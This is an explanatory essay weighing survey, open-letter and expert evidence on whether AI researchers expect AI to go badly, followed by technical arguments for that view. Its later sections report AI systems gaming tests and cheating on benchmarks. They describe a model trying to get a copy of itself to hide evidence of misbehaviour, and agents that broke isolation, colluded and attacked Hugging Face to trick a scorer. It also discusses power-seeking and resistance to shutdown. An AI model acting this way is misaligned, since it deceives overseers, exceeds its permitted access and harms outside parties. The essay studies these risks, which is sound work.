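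Grace answers that money for this kind of work has been easy to find, so her team has little reason to please any particular funder. Much of it went on payments to respondents, intended to reduce nonresponse bias. She told the magazine that she had written one of the best pieces on the arguments against expecting AI to cause extinction. The team publicly registered its plan for the 2023 survey and released the anonymised answers, so critics can check the analysis.

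Funding is more likely to have affected the choice of questions than the answers. A group worried about extinction will ask about extinction, and respondents who have barely thought about it will still give a number. But other organisations have found similar results. Grace and colleagues cite a 2022 survey of researchers in computational linguistics, in which 36% agreed that decisions made by AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century as bad as all-out nuclear war. Only 327 of about 6,300 people took part, and "plausibly" could mean almost any probability, so this is rough support. In a 2023 poll of 216 computer science professors, 72% were optimistic about where AI would end up and 17% were pessimistic.

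### Experts in AI, amateurs at forecasting

Dietterich doubts that most respondents carry out a careful risk analysis, and he is surely right, since the whole 2023 questionnaire took about 16 minutes. Grace and colleagues themselves say that experts often forecast badly in their own subjects, and that their respondents disagree too widely for many of them to be close to the truth. Averaging the answers can cancel out individual errors but not a mistake that most respondents share.

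Grace argues that the survey tests a widespread assumption that nobody who works in AI is worried about extinction, and that rough guesses are enough to refute it. She adds that governments can't avoid acting on guesses about AI, because any decision to speed it up or regulate it depends on one.

Researchers' lack of forecasting skill doesn't undermine a claim about what they expect. It becomes a problem when someone concludes from a median answer of 10% that the risk is 10%. Their inconsistency is a bigger problem for the claim, because a person whose answer depends on the wording may not have a settled expectation for a survey to measure.

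### Missing companies and old answers

The staff of frontier developers are probably under-represented in the 2024 sample, but there are too few of them to change the overall result much. Suppose they should make up a tenth of the sample and none took part. If all of them would have given at least 10%, including them would raise the share from 51% to about 56%. If none would have, the share would fall to about 46%. Their absence matters more to anyone who gives their opinions extra weight because they have seen the newest systems.

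The age of the answers could matter more, since they predate the Hugging Face attack and the calls for a slower pace. The Cybernews poll of 103 researchers was taken afterwards, from 1 to 9 October 2026. According to Playtech's Romanian report on the poll, *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 30% of respondents found it very plausible that a self-improving AI system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33% found it somewhat plausible.

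Even so, 48.5% of them expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run, compared with 29% who expected it to be bad. The poll can't measure how far opinion has moved, but it gives some reason to doubt that the events of 2026 have made most researchers pessimistic.

### Why only 3% named existential risk

The 3% figure comes from a University College London (UCL) survey reported in *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026). In June and July 2024, the team emailed 99,516 people who had recently published papers on AI, and it analysed 4,260 responses. The team asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and sorted the 3,718 written answers by hand into 51 categories. Existential risk accounted for 3.4%.

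Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, an article by the same team, answers its own question with "Our survey suggests not". The open question can't support that conclusion because it measures *salience*, or which worry comes to mind first, while the AI Impacts questions measure probability. Suppose 100 researchers all put the chance of extinction at 10%, but 97 of them worry more about misinformation. Then 3% would name extinction, the median probability would be 10%, and both results would be accurate. Someone could also name extinction because it would be so terrible, while thinking it very unlikely.

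No single worry dominated the answers. Malicious use was the most common at 10.6%, followed by misuse at 9.9% and misinformation at 8.8%. Existential risk was about a third as common as malicious use. The team counted "alignment and control" (4.0%) and "disempowerment" (1.0%) separately, though both overlap with the AI Impacts questions. Adding them to existential risk still gives a small minority, at most 8.4%. The true total may be lower because the team could put one answer into several categories.

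The UCL figures are good evidence that few researchers regard extinction as *the* problem with AI. AI Impacts' respondents appear to agree, since more of them express serious concern about misinformation than about misaligned AI. Another result from O'Donovan and colleagues is more useful for judging whether most researchers expect AI to go badly. Only 9% thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits, while 87% thought the benefits were at least as large.

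Each team has criticised the other's methods. O'Donovan and colleagues argue that asking researchers for probabilities treats them as if they had special knowledge of the future and hides how uncertain they are. AI Impacts replies that the UCL survey had a response rate of only 4%, compared with 15% for its own in 2023. That comparison is a little unfair, because the 4% covers only the responses that UCL analysed, while the 15% covers everyone who answered anything. If only people who finished are counted, the rates were about 5% and 14%. UCL's sample is therefore more prone to nonresponse bias, though it includes many researchers who don't publish at the six venues that AI Impacts uses.

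A few of the UCL answers come closer to the view that AI will go badly unless it is carefully directed, because they are about how people develop it. Development for profit (3.2%), irresponsibility (3.0%) and the speed of progress (1.6%) together came up about twice as often as existential risk. But the question didn't cover how bad these researchers expected the results of careless development to be, or whether they thought more care would prevent them.

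## What researchers have signed and said in public

Survey respondents are anonymous, but many people who work on AI have also stated their views under their own names. More than a thousand employees of AI companies signed a letter in July 2026, and that September several well-known researchers warned of disaster in unusually blunt terms. These statements prove that some of the most senior people in the field are worried, but not that most researchers are. None of the four main open letters since 2023 contains a probability or a claim that a bad outcome is more likely than a good one.

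The closest statement to the view that advanced AI will go badly unless it is carefully directed comes from one person, Paul Christiano, a safety researcher on the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. According to the introduction to his published lectures, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano, 2026), he thinks there would be about a 50% chance of an AI takeover if people built AI as fast and as easily as they could.

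### Four open letters

| Letter | Date | Signatures | What the signatories want |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter | March 2023 | More than 50,000 | A pause of at least six months in training models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best |
| Extinction statement | May 2023 | Hundreds at release | A global effort to reduce the risk of extinction |
| Superintelligence statement | October 2025 | 71,390 | A ban on building superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and the public supports it |
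| Pacing the Frontier | July 2026 | 1,324 | Tools for slowing AI development if that becomes necessary |

All four fit the serious-risk reading best, though the pause letter, which the nonprofit Future of Life Institute organised, also partly fits the conditional reading. Its signatories warned of "profound risks to society and humanity" and wrote that the planning and management such a technology needs "is not happening" (text reproduced in Stein-Perlman 2023, *FLI open letter*). They described the companies as caught in an "out-of-control race" (Mila, *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*). But they thought humanity could "enjoy a flourishing future with AI".

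So the signatories believed that care was lacking and that a good future was possible. They didn't say how likely disaster would be if the companies carried on as they were, so their signatures don't show whether they expected AI to go badly without careful direction. AI researchers such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell signed, as did the businessman Elon Musk and the historian Yuval Noah Harari, and the total of more than 50,000 doesn't separate researchers from others. The organiser, the Future of Life Institute, warns in its *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that its answers may not reflect the signatories' views, so those answers can't establish what the signatories expected either.

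The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* says that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and compares the risk to pandemics and nuclear war. According to its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, the center, a nonprofit, wanted to show how many experts took the most severe risks seriously, and it checked signatures by email or personal contact.

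This list is the easiest of the four to check for researchers, because the center labels each name. Of the first fifty people it shows, the center classes 29 as AI scientists, including Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. The other 21 include Bill Gates, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, and a climate scientist. The most famous names come first, so the proportion of AI scientists may differ further down, but more than 100 AI professors had signed by the day of its release.

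The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* takes a stronger position. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, which it defines as AI that can significantly outperform all humans at essentially all mental tasks. The ban would last until scientists broadly agree that superintelligence can be built safely and kept under control, and the public strongly supports building it. A ban would delay any benefits of superintelligence as well as its dangers, so signing suggests more worry than agreeing that a risk deserves priority does.

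People can sign it without expecting disaster, just as an airline can ground a new aircraft until inspectors approve it without expecting a crash. Some may also have signed because they think the public should have a say, whatever the risk. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* notes that the signatories include five Nobel laureates and several religious leaders. Of the 71,390 signatures, 5,000 came from a parallel petition by another group, Ekō. Nobody has published a count of the AI researchers among the signatories.

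### The employees' letter

The July 2026 letter is most useful as evidence of what staff at frontier developers believe, since the surveys don't reach them well. Its signatories see "a real risk" that AI will develop "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems", according to the text quoted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. They say each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and they ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the means to slow down together. They don't ask anyone to slow down yet, as The Decoder points out in *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

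A copy of the list made on the day of publication has 1,134 signatories, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*). The total passed 1,200 the next day (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*) and had reached 1,324 by the time Willison (2026) wrote about it in early August. The signatories include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They also include a recruiter, an account executive and a content producer. Many others gave their job only as "member of technical staff", or gave none, so the list doesn't show how many signatories do research.

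Seventy signatories left a public comment, and their reasons for signing varied widely. Nate Kratzer, a data scientist at Meta, wrote "I think the most likely outcomes are good", but considered the risk of catastrophe high enough to take seriously, a view that closely matches the serious-risk reading. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic didn't think the pace of development was dangerous yet. Danny Sawyer of Google warned that slowing AI down carelessly could do more harm than good, and signed because he wanted any attempt to be well planned. One anonymous Google employee supported more caution "even if the risk is very low".

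Others came closer to saying that advanced AI will go badly unless it is carefully directed. Elizabeth Edwards-Appell, an operations manager at Anthropic, said the industry is trying to build things smarter than humans without knowing how to control them, and called this "an insane and suicidal thing to do". Jasmine Wang of OpenAI worried about a race that leaves too little time for safety "unless we change companies' default incentives". She and the anonymous Google employee signed the same text, although one may think the danger is very small and the other may think it is large. The 70 comments come from only 6% of the signatories, and people with strong views were probably more likely to write one, so the comments are better evidence of the range of opinion among signatories than of the typical view.

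### What signatures can prove

A signature on the extinction statement doesn't show how likely the signer thinks extinction is, because the statement only calls reducing the risk a priority. A researcher who puts the chance of human extinction from AI at 1% has ample reason to sign, since with about eight billion people alive, that is an expected loss of 80 million lives. A colleague who puts the chance at 60% would sign it too.

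An open letter also lacks a survey's record of how many people were invited to take part. Anthropic's 533 signatories would be a majority of its staff only if it employed fewer than 1,066 people. Counting only its researchers would mean removing the signatories who aren't researchers as well. The numbers are small compared with the wider field. Even if all 1,324 signatories of the July letter had been among the 19,874 addresses Grace's team wrote to in 2024, they would have made up less than 7% of the total.

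People who didn't sign can't be counted as opponents. A researcher may be very worried and still not sign because she dislikes the proposed remedy, fears her employer's reaction or never saw the letter. The number of signatures, high or low, is weak evidence of how many researchers are worried.

Adding up the letters' signatures would count some people more than once. Amodei, John Schulman, Wojciech Zaremba, Anca Dragan and Dawn Song signed both the 2023 extinction statement and the 2026 employees' letter. Hinton and Bengio, who also signed the extinction statement, joined Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic and others in writing a September 2026 paper on the possibility of an intelligence explosion. Pachocki and Clark had signed the employees' letter two months earlier.

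The signatures on the 2023 extinction statement show that some people who understand AI worry about extinction. A few expert signatures are enough to establish that, but measuring how widespread the worry is requires surveys, despite their problems with nonresponse.

### The warnings of September 2026

Individuals can state their beliefs more precisely than the signatories of a shared text can, though Jacob Coxon gave no probability when he resigned on 8 September 2026 and claimed that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first stage of building a language model.

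He also qualified the claim in the same thread, writing that at OpenAI "many have not deeply internalised the civilisational stakes", as quoted in NDTV's *AI Could Kill Us All By Decade-End*. By his own account, the belief isn't universal even at the two companies he knew. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* reports that he later told CNN "right now there's no risk of extinction", because current models aren't intelligent enough, and told the Wall Street Journal that things "could be out of control already" by the end of 2027. The 2027 date is earlier than the one in his thread, but it refers to losing control of AI, not to everyone dying.

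In a reply to Coxon, Evan Hubinger put the chance of human extinction within the next decade at more than 10%. A summary above the Los Angeles Times article on the exchange changes the period to "this decade", which shortens it from ten years to little more than three. Hubinger added that he thought the risk from present models was low. He worries about superintelligence emerging from AI that improves itself, and he conceded that Anthropic doesn't yet have a plan for aligning such a system.

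Hubinger's figure reflects much more concern than the 10% median in the 2024 survey, though the numbers are similar. The survey question also covered permanent disempowerment and had no time limit, while he meant the death of every human within ten years. A typical survey respondent would presumably put the chance of that narrower outcome well under 10%. Even so, "more than 10%" supports only the serious-risk reading, and Hubinger didn't say how his estimate would change if companies took more or less care.

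Hinton agreed cautiously, saying that a 10% chance of extinction in that period was not an unreasonable estimate, according to Antena 3's *Avertismentul unui membru din conducerea OpenAI*, a Romanian report based on a Business Insider article. In August he had told CNN he put the chance of AI causing a catastrophe at 10% to 20%, but added that anyone who estimates such probabilities "is really just making a wild guess", as Scribner (2026) reports in *Here's how AI could kill us all*. That caveat is a good reason not to infer from the two figures that at least half of the total risk falls within the next ten years, as they would imply if he meant both literally and had the same outcome in mind.

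These warnings are all forecasts about AI systems more capable than those now in use, and they depend on how quickly such systems arrive and how well people prepare. Coxon and Hubinger both said they were not warning about current systems. Scribner cites the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the evidence, for the conclusion that today's systems can't cause humanity to lose control.

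Christiano made that dependence explicit. The day after Coxon resigned, he wrote that he saw "a meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", and that the industry was not on track to make the risk acceptable. He also expects people to lose control of superintelligence for good if they build it "without more robust alignment", meaning he thinks that outcome is more likely than not under that condition. Raj quotes both statements in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*. Christiano was less definite about what would follow, writing that most people "could" die, according to Mint's *After Anthropic's Jacob Coxon, OpenAI's new safety hire Paul Christiano warns*.

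The condition in that forecast concerns alignment methods, and developers could take great care and still fail to find better ones. Christiano's estimate from his lectures later in the year is closer to the default outcome, because it assumes that people build AI "as fast and as easily" as they can. The summary published with the lectures gives his estimate of the chance of takeover as "something like a coin flip". Rob Wiblin, who wrote an introduction to them, puts it at "perhaps as high as 50%" without significant extra precautions, which sounds more like an upper limit. Christiano hopes that people will do better, but thinks the risk would remain exceptionally high even with realistic policies.

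In the same lectures, according to Antena 3, he told his audience that for most of them the likeliest scenario was death in an accident caused by AI. That pessimistic statement is hard to reconcile with his estimate of a risk of about 50% in the careless case and less in the others. He may have meant only that AI was the likeliest of many possible causes of death, which could be true even if its probability were well below 50%. The quotation also comes through a Romanian translation, so the conditional estimate is the safer guide to his view.

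### Whether commercial interest explains the warnings

Many of the people who issue these warnings work for companies that sell AI. When the extinction statement appeared, the Los Angeles Times' *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023) raised the question of whether it was a marketing ploy, since warning that AI could cause extinction also implies that it is very powerful. Three years later the newspaper reported a suspicion that large AI companies talk about danger to attract regulation that would keep out new competitors.

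Either motive could explain some support for the employees' letter. OpenAI endorsed it, in a statement that thezvi quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, so employees there were hardly defying the company by signing. The request also requires nothing of the companies for now, because it is for tools that governments might use later. But 267 of the first 1,134 signatories withheld their names. Some may simply value their privacy, but others must have thought that signing could harm them.

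Self-interest is a poor explanation for the more specific warnings. Coxon gave up his job and accused the company of "gambling with our lives". Hubinger, a head of alignment research, risked embarrassing his current employer by admitting that it has no plan for the most dangerous systems. Companies gain little from such statements. Altman, who has more to gain from AI than almost anyone, told a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). He may have said this for public relations, but the attack on Hugging Face had already forced OpenAI to pause its own training.

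In 2023, surveyed researchers in industry and at universities had the same median answer on extinction or disempowerment. If commercial interest were behind the concern, those in industry should have reported more of it. Respondents also had no publicity to gain, because their answers were anonymous.

Worried people tend to become safety specialists, and this may matter more than money, especially since the specialists' work is important only if they are right. Hubinger and Christiano are both safety specialists, but Coxon's job was to make models more capable. So is that of Nicholas Joseph, who leads pretraining at Anthropic. Joseph signed the employees' letter, though his comment was milder. He said rapid progress "might be dangerous for society", so it would be prudent to be able to slow down.

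Coxon claimed that public statements understate the concern because executives and senior researchers soften their language for the press and "express fear privately". Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, partly supported him, writing in a personal capacity that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction or something similarly bad, according to LBC's *They're gambling with our lives*. Both men were in a position to know what their colleagues say, but neither estimated how many of them hold this belief or how likely they think extinction is.

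## The view that harm is the default: technical reasons

People who publicly warn of disaster rarely explain why they expect it, but their view is based on a technical argument. In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that nearly any capable goal-seeking machine would try to acquire resources and avoid being switched off. Nick Bostrom and Stuart Russell later developed the argument in books, and Yudkowsky and Soares took it furthest in a 2025 book. All of them believe that a powerful AI is easier to build than one that is also safe.

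If they are right, the conditional probability of a bad outcome without special care is high, even if the overall probability is low.

### Why a safe design can't be cheaper

Every AI design that is both workable and safe is also a workable design. So the cheapest safe design can't cost less than the cheapest design of any kind:

lowest cost of a safe, workable design ≥ lowest cost of a workable design

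Suppose a company has five possible designs for a system, costing $1 billion, $2 billion, $3 billion, $4 billion and $5 billion, and only the $3 billion and $5 billion designs are safe. A careless company would build the $1 billion design, while a careful one would spend $3 billion. If the $1 billion design happened to be safe, both would build it, and being careful would cost nothing extra. A safe design can also take more time or computing power, or perform less well.

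This argument is sound, but it applies to every technology. Safe bridges are a subset of bridges, yet people don't conclude that bridges are dangerous by default. A bridge that collapses is useless, and its builders soon find out, so even the cheapest workable design is fairly safe. People who expect harm by default think AI is different because a system can do everything its buyers want and still have a dangerous flaw that stays hidden until the system is powerful enough for the flaw to matter.

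A design that saves its developer $1 billion but does $5 billion of damage to other people is still the cheapest option for a developer who doesn't pay for the damage. The technical dispute is about whether the cheapest capable design happens to be safe, not whether competition pushes companies towards designs like this. There are four main reasons to think the cheapest design won't be safe.

### Objectives that leave things out

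Developers train an AI system by rewarding behaviour that scores well on some measure. They can't measure whether advice will be good for a user over her lifetime, so they measure something else, such as whether she liked the answer. A measurable target that stands in for what they want is called a *proxy objective*.

The trouble starts when they select for high scores. Suppose each candidate system's score is its true value plus an error unrelated to that value. If value and error are both normally distributed with mean zero and equal variance, then:

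expected value given the score = score × variance of value / (variance of value + variance of error) = score / 2

So a candidate that scores 4 has an expected true value of 2. Its score is due partly to quality and partly to luck, and picking the highest score selects for both.

Random error of this kind in a proxy makes the chosen system less valuable than its score, but it would not make harm the default. Choosing higher scores still gives better systems on average. If value and error each have a standard deviation of 1, a candidate that scores 8 has an expected value of 4, and one that scores 4 has only about a 0.2% chance of a true value below zero.

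The problem gets worse when a system can raise its score by using up something the proxy leaves out. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses this with a model in which people care about several features of the world but the machine's objective covers only some of them. In one example, a system chooses what people see online. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but the proxy covers only the first two. Users have limited attention, which the model represents by capping the sum of the squares of the four values at 100.

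With starting values chosen here for illustration, it could go like this:

| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy total | True total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first both totals rise, and the designers have good reason to be pleased. After the midpoint, the system can only raise its proxy score by taking attention away from diversity and well-being, and people end up worse off than before the system started.

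Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that something similar happens with any fixed objective that leaves out a feature, however the system pursues it, and that the loss can be arbitrarily large. Their proof assumes that people want more of every feature, that the features compete for limited resources, and that the system keeps pursuing the same objective indefinitely. It also assumes that trade-offs eventually stop being worthwhile and that at least one omitted feature can fall very low. In the table, the omitted features stop at zero, so the loss is limited.

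Real developers revise their objectives often, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that this can solve the problem. If people regularly replace the proxy with one that covers whatever they currently care about most, each replacement can leave them better off. This works only if the system doesn't waste resources, change the world faster than people can react, or interfere with their ability to change its objective. If it could waste resources freely, the best guarantee would be to switch it off immediately.

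This supports the conditional reading more directly than most of the evidence, because the same system does harm when left alone and good when people keep correcting it. But ordinary development already includes some correction, so the theorem doesn't establish how bad the default would be. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) notes that economists have studied a similar problem for decades. An employer who can't watch everything a worker does has to design incentives that the worker may exploit, yet most businesses survive.

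Experiments suggest that the harm depends heavily on the setting. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) trained 11 language models to please simulated users. Half of the users were easy to exploit, such as a 23-year-old who hoped to work in fashion and wanted to hear that smoking to stay thin was a good idea. The other half were open to better advice. The training didn't force the models to do harm, because they could earn high scores from the exploitable users without encouraging them, for example by improving their own tone.

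Larger models exploited vulnerable users less when acting as a life coach (a correlation of −0.84 between size and exploitation), but more when giving general advice (+0.81) or discussing politics (+0.72), where exploitation meant telling people what they already believed. So the easiest way to score highly was relatively safe in the first setting and harmful in the other two. Most existing safety tests also failed to predict which models would do worst. The models were far smaller than those of frontier developers, and another language model played the users, so the effects may differ in size for frontier models and real users.

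### Many goals fit the same training

Even with a perfect measure, training would reward only behaviour, and very different goals can produce the same behaviour. Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to play a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. An agent trying to reach the coin would have earned the same reward as one trying to go right. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level.

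Some people generalise this into a *counting argument*. According to *Counting arguments in AI safety*, the argument is that a superintelligent AI will end up with one of a vast number of possible goals, only a tiny fraction of which are compatible with human survival. So unless there is good reason to think that training favours those goals, we should expect it to have one of the others.

The argument looks strong in a simple numerical example. Suppose a system will face ten kinds of situation that never came up in training, with two possible actions in each. It could behave in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways across these situations, all consistent with a perfect training record, and its developers want only one of them. If all were equally likely, the chance of getting the right one would be less than 0.1%.

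Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope reject this reasoning in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, a 2024 essay for the blog AI Optimists. They criticize a version from Joe Carlsmith's report on *scheming*, in which an AI pretends to share its developers' aims while planning to escape and gain power. The argument is that there are more possible schemers than honest systems because schemers could have a huge variety of goals.

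Belrose and Pope object that the same reasoning would show that neural networks can't learn anything. Countless ways of labelling pictures of cats and dogs fit a given set of training pictures, and almost all of them get new pictures wrong. Yet trained networks get most new pictures right. Training strongly favours some solutions over others, so counting the possible solutions doesn't show how likely training is to produce each one.

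They are right that the raw count alone is very weak evidence, but their objection doesn't show that training favours the goals developers want. New pictures of cats look much like old ones, whereas an AI that could overpower its developers would be in a situation unlike anything in its training. The agent in the coin game learned to play well but still learned the wrong goal. The dispute is therefore about which goals training tends to produce in very capable systems, and researchers can't observe that yet.

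According to their critics in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Yudkowsky and Soares are confident that training methods anything like today's would give AIs preferences very different from people's, and that superhuman AIs would kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing those preferences. They compare training to natural selection, which favoured people who left more descendants, yet produced many people who use contraception.

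The critics object that this theory cannot be tested. They are partly right, since nobody can safely test what a superintelligence would do. But researchers can use present systems to test some of the argument's claims, such as whether models keep to their intended goals outside their training. The experiments described below have had mixed results.

### Why power helps with almost any goal

Researchers who hold this view worry that almost any goal gives a capable AI a reason to pursue certain *instrumental goals*, meaning things that are useful for nearly any purpose, such as resources and continued operation. An AI that cared only about sorting pebbles would be harmless if it stuck to pebbles, but it could also have a reason to acquire resources. In Russell's example, a robot sent to fetch coffee has a reason to stop people from switching it off, even if nobody gave it a desire to survive,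 because it can't fetch the coffee if it is off.

Alexander Turner and colleagues turned this idea into a theorem in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019). They studied how a perfect decision-maker would act in problems with a finite number of states, each with its own reward. Suppose it can either shut down, which leads to one final state, or keep running, which lets it choose among three others. If someone assigned rewards to these four states at random, there would be a 75% chance that it had to keep running to reach the best one. With 99 states to choose from instead of three, the chance would be 99%.

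Their result doesn't depend on rewards being random. For any four different rewards, staying on is the better choice in 18 of the 24 ways to distribute them among the four states. In this sense, surviving and keeping options open is the better choice for most goals.

Even in this idealised setting, a move that leads to more power than another can be less likely to be the best choice. An appendix to the paper gives an example in which the two moves lead to power of 3/4 and 2/3 on the paper's scale.

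Trained systems raise bigger difficulties for the theorem because they aren't perfect decision-makers. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) extends it to many imperfect decision-makers, as long as changing their settings can turn them towards different outcomes. But Turner writes in his thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), that the prediction holds only "insofar as learned policies optimize the reward function they were trained on". The agent in the coin game didn't optimize its reward function once the coin had moved.

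Counting reward functions also has the same weakness as counting goals, because developers don't choose rewards at random. They could choose from the minority that favour shutting down when asked. Turner himself has since become a critic of counting arguments. The theorem gives a reason to expect power-seeking from a system that pursues a distant outcome very effectively, whatever the outcome, but it doesn't show that training will produce such a system.

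### Narrow training with wide effects

Good behaviour in tests does not always carry over to real use, so developers cannot rely on tests to identify and discard every system with bad goals. They can only test a model in situations they can set up, and nobody can safely give a model a real chance to take control of the world. They have to infer how it would behave given that chance from how it behaves elsewhere.

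Several recent experiments show how badly such inferences can fail. Jan Betley and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4o extra training (*fine-tuning*) on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect called *emergent misalignment*. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, by Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), reports the same effect from training on wrong advice in eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. A model trained on wrong car advice suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme when asked for quick ways to make money.

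They also produced the effect with *reinforcement learning*, in which a model learns from the scores its own answers receive. These scores give the model much less information than example answers do, so the researchers suspect that training can easily bring out the bad behaviour. They found a pattern of activity inside GPT-4o that they call a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original model misbehave, and suppressing it made the misaligned models behave better. This would help explain why narrow training has such broad effects, because training on bad advice about cars seems to strengthen a general tendency that the model had already picked up from its training data.

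The effect can be large in smaller models too. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports that the open model OLMo 3 7B gave acceptable answers more than 95% of the time before such training, while versions trained on wrong advice gave misaligned answers more than 40% of the time. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), the rate of misaligned answers was 26.8% after training on medical data, 34.5% after financial data and 27.3% after sports data, with 1,344 answers from each model. Many of the questions in such tests invite misaligned answers, for example by asking what the model would do if it ruled the world, so these percentages don't measure how often the models misbehave in everyday use.

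The researchers chose the bad advice on purpose, so the experiments are more worrying to someone who expects developers to be incompetent than to someone who expects them to be merely careless. Ordinary training data seems to dilute the effect. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trained six models on an equal mix of harmful advice and ordinary conversations, and only one showed significant emergent misalignment (18%, plus or minus 8 points).

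The misalignment is also easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues needed only 200 harmless examples to remove it from a model trained on insecure code. If fixes are usually that easy, a safe design takes barely more work than an unsafe one, and the subset argument has little practical importance. But a developer has to notice the problem before fixing it, and this one was easy to notice. A model that gave bad answers only when it had something to gain would be much harder to catch.

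### Learning to cheat

Careless developers are more likely to cause *reward hacking*, where a system scores well on its proxy objective in a way its designers didn't want. A programming model might get its code marked as correct without solving the problem. The model finds the loophole during ordinary training, even if nobody supplies bad examples.

Researchers at Anthropic reported in 2025 that models that learned to cheat in the company's own training environments also began to misbehave in unrelated tests. This would be strong evidence for harm by default if it held for AI training in general. Golechha, Black and Bloom tried to reproduce the finding in four open models at the UK government's AI Security Institute, and reported the results in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (2026).

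They gave the models programming tasks with known loopholes. In one version, the instructions described the loopholes and prohibited their use. All four models learned to cheat anyway under most of the training settings. In another version, the models first read about 70,000 invented documents on the loopholes, and the later instructions didn't mention the loopholes. Two of the four models then learned to cheat.

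The wider misbehaviour was much less consistent. The models that learned to cheat from the documents had overall misalignment scores between 5.7% and 12.8%, and most of the increase came from a single test of whether a model would frame a colleague. One model misbehaved 65% of the time on that test, but only 4% of the time on a test of whether it would disrupt monitoring. Its score is hard to interpret because a comparison model that had no chance to cheat also drifted towards misbehaviour. When the team combined the documents with the instructions, the largest model's misalignment score fell.

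Wang and colleagues' results are also mixed. Models that cheated on real programming tasks became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, but not broadly malicious. So reward hacking is easy to produce and sometimes spreads to other kinds of misbehaviour, but nobody can yet predict when. Anthropic's team also found ways to prevent the spread, including more varied safety training.

Cheating is common in the latest commercial models too. In June 2026, METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model it had evaluated with its standard set-up (METR, 2026). METR counts a model as cheating if it raises its score by exploiting faults in the test or using forbidden methods.

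GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so often that METR didn't regard any of its three estimates of the model's ability as reliable. METR estimates the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model can complete half the time. The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. Leaving out the attempts that involved cheating gave 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours.

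METR found the results partly reassuring. The model's cheating and its attempts to hide misbehaviour were fairly overt, which suggests to METR that OpenAI would also notice something worse, such as systematic attempts to gain power. METR would worry more if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned not to get caught. OpenAI had already told METR of cases in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour.

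This makes safety tests hard to interpret. A clean result could mean that training fixed the problem or hid it, and METR says outsiders can't tell which with ordinary tests before release. OpenAI's legal and communications staff reviewed METR's post, although METR says it didn't change any conclusions as a result.

### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a July 2026 test of their ability to exploit weaknesses in software. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), which METR published, gives the best account of why. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had access to about 1,300 records of what individual agents did and the reasoning they wrote as they worked.

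OpenAI had intended to isolate the agents from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files over several days. About 700 joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI didn't plan to release, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

The agents seem to have broken into Hugging Face's systems mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it. Many of them had tasks that were accidentally impossible to complete as instructed. The test's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its targets have this fault. The agents soon worked out the answers by a forbidden route, but they believed the scorer would check how they had found them. OpenAI hadn't set up such a check, so the agents could have got full marks just by submitting the answers.

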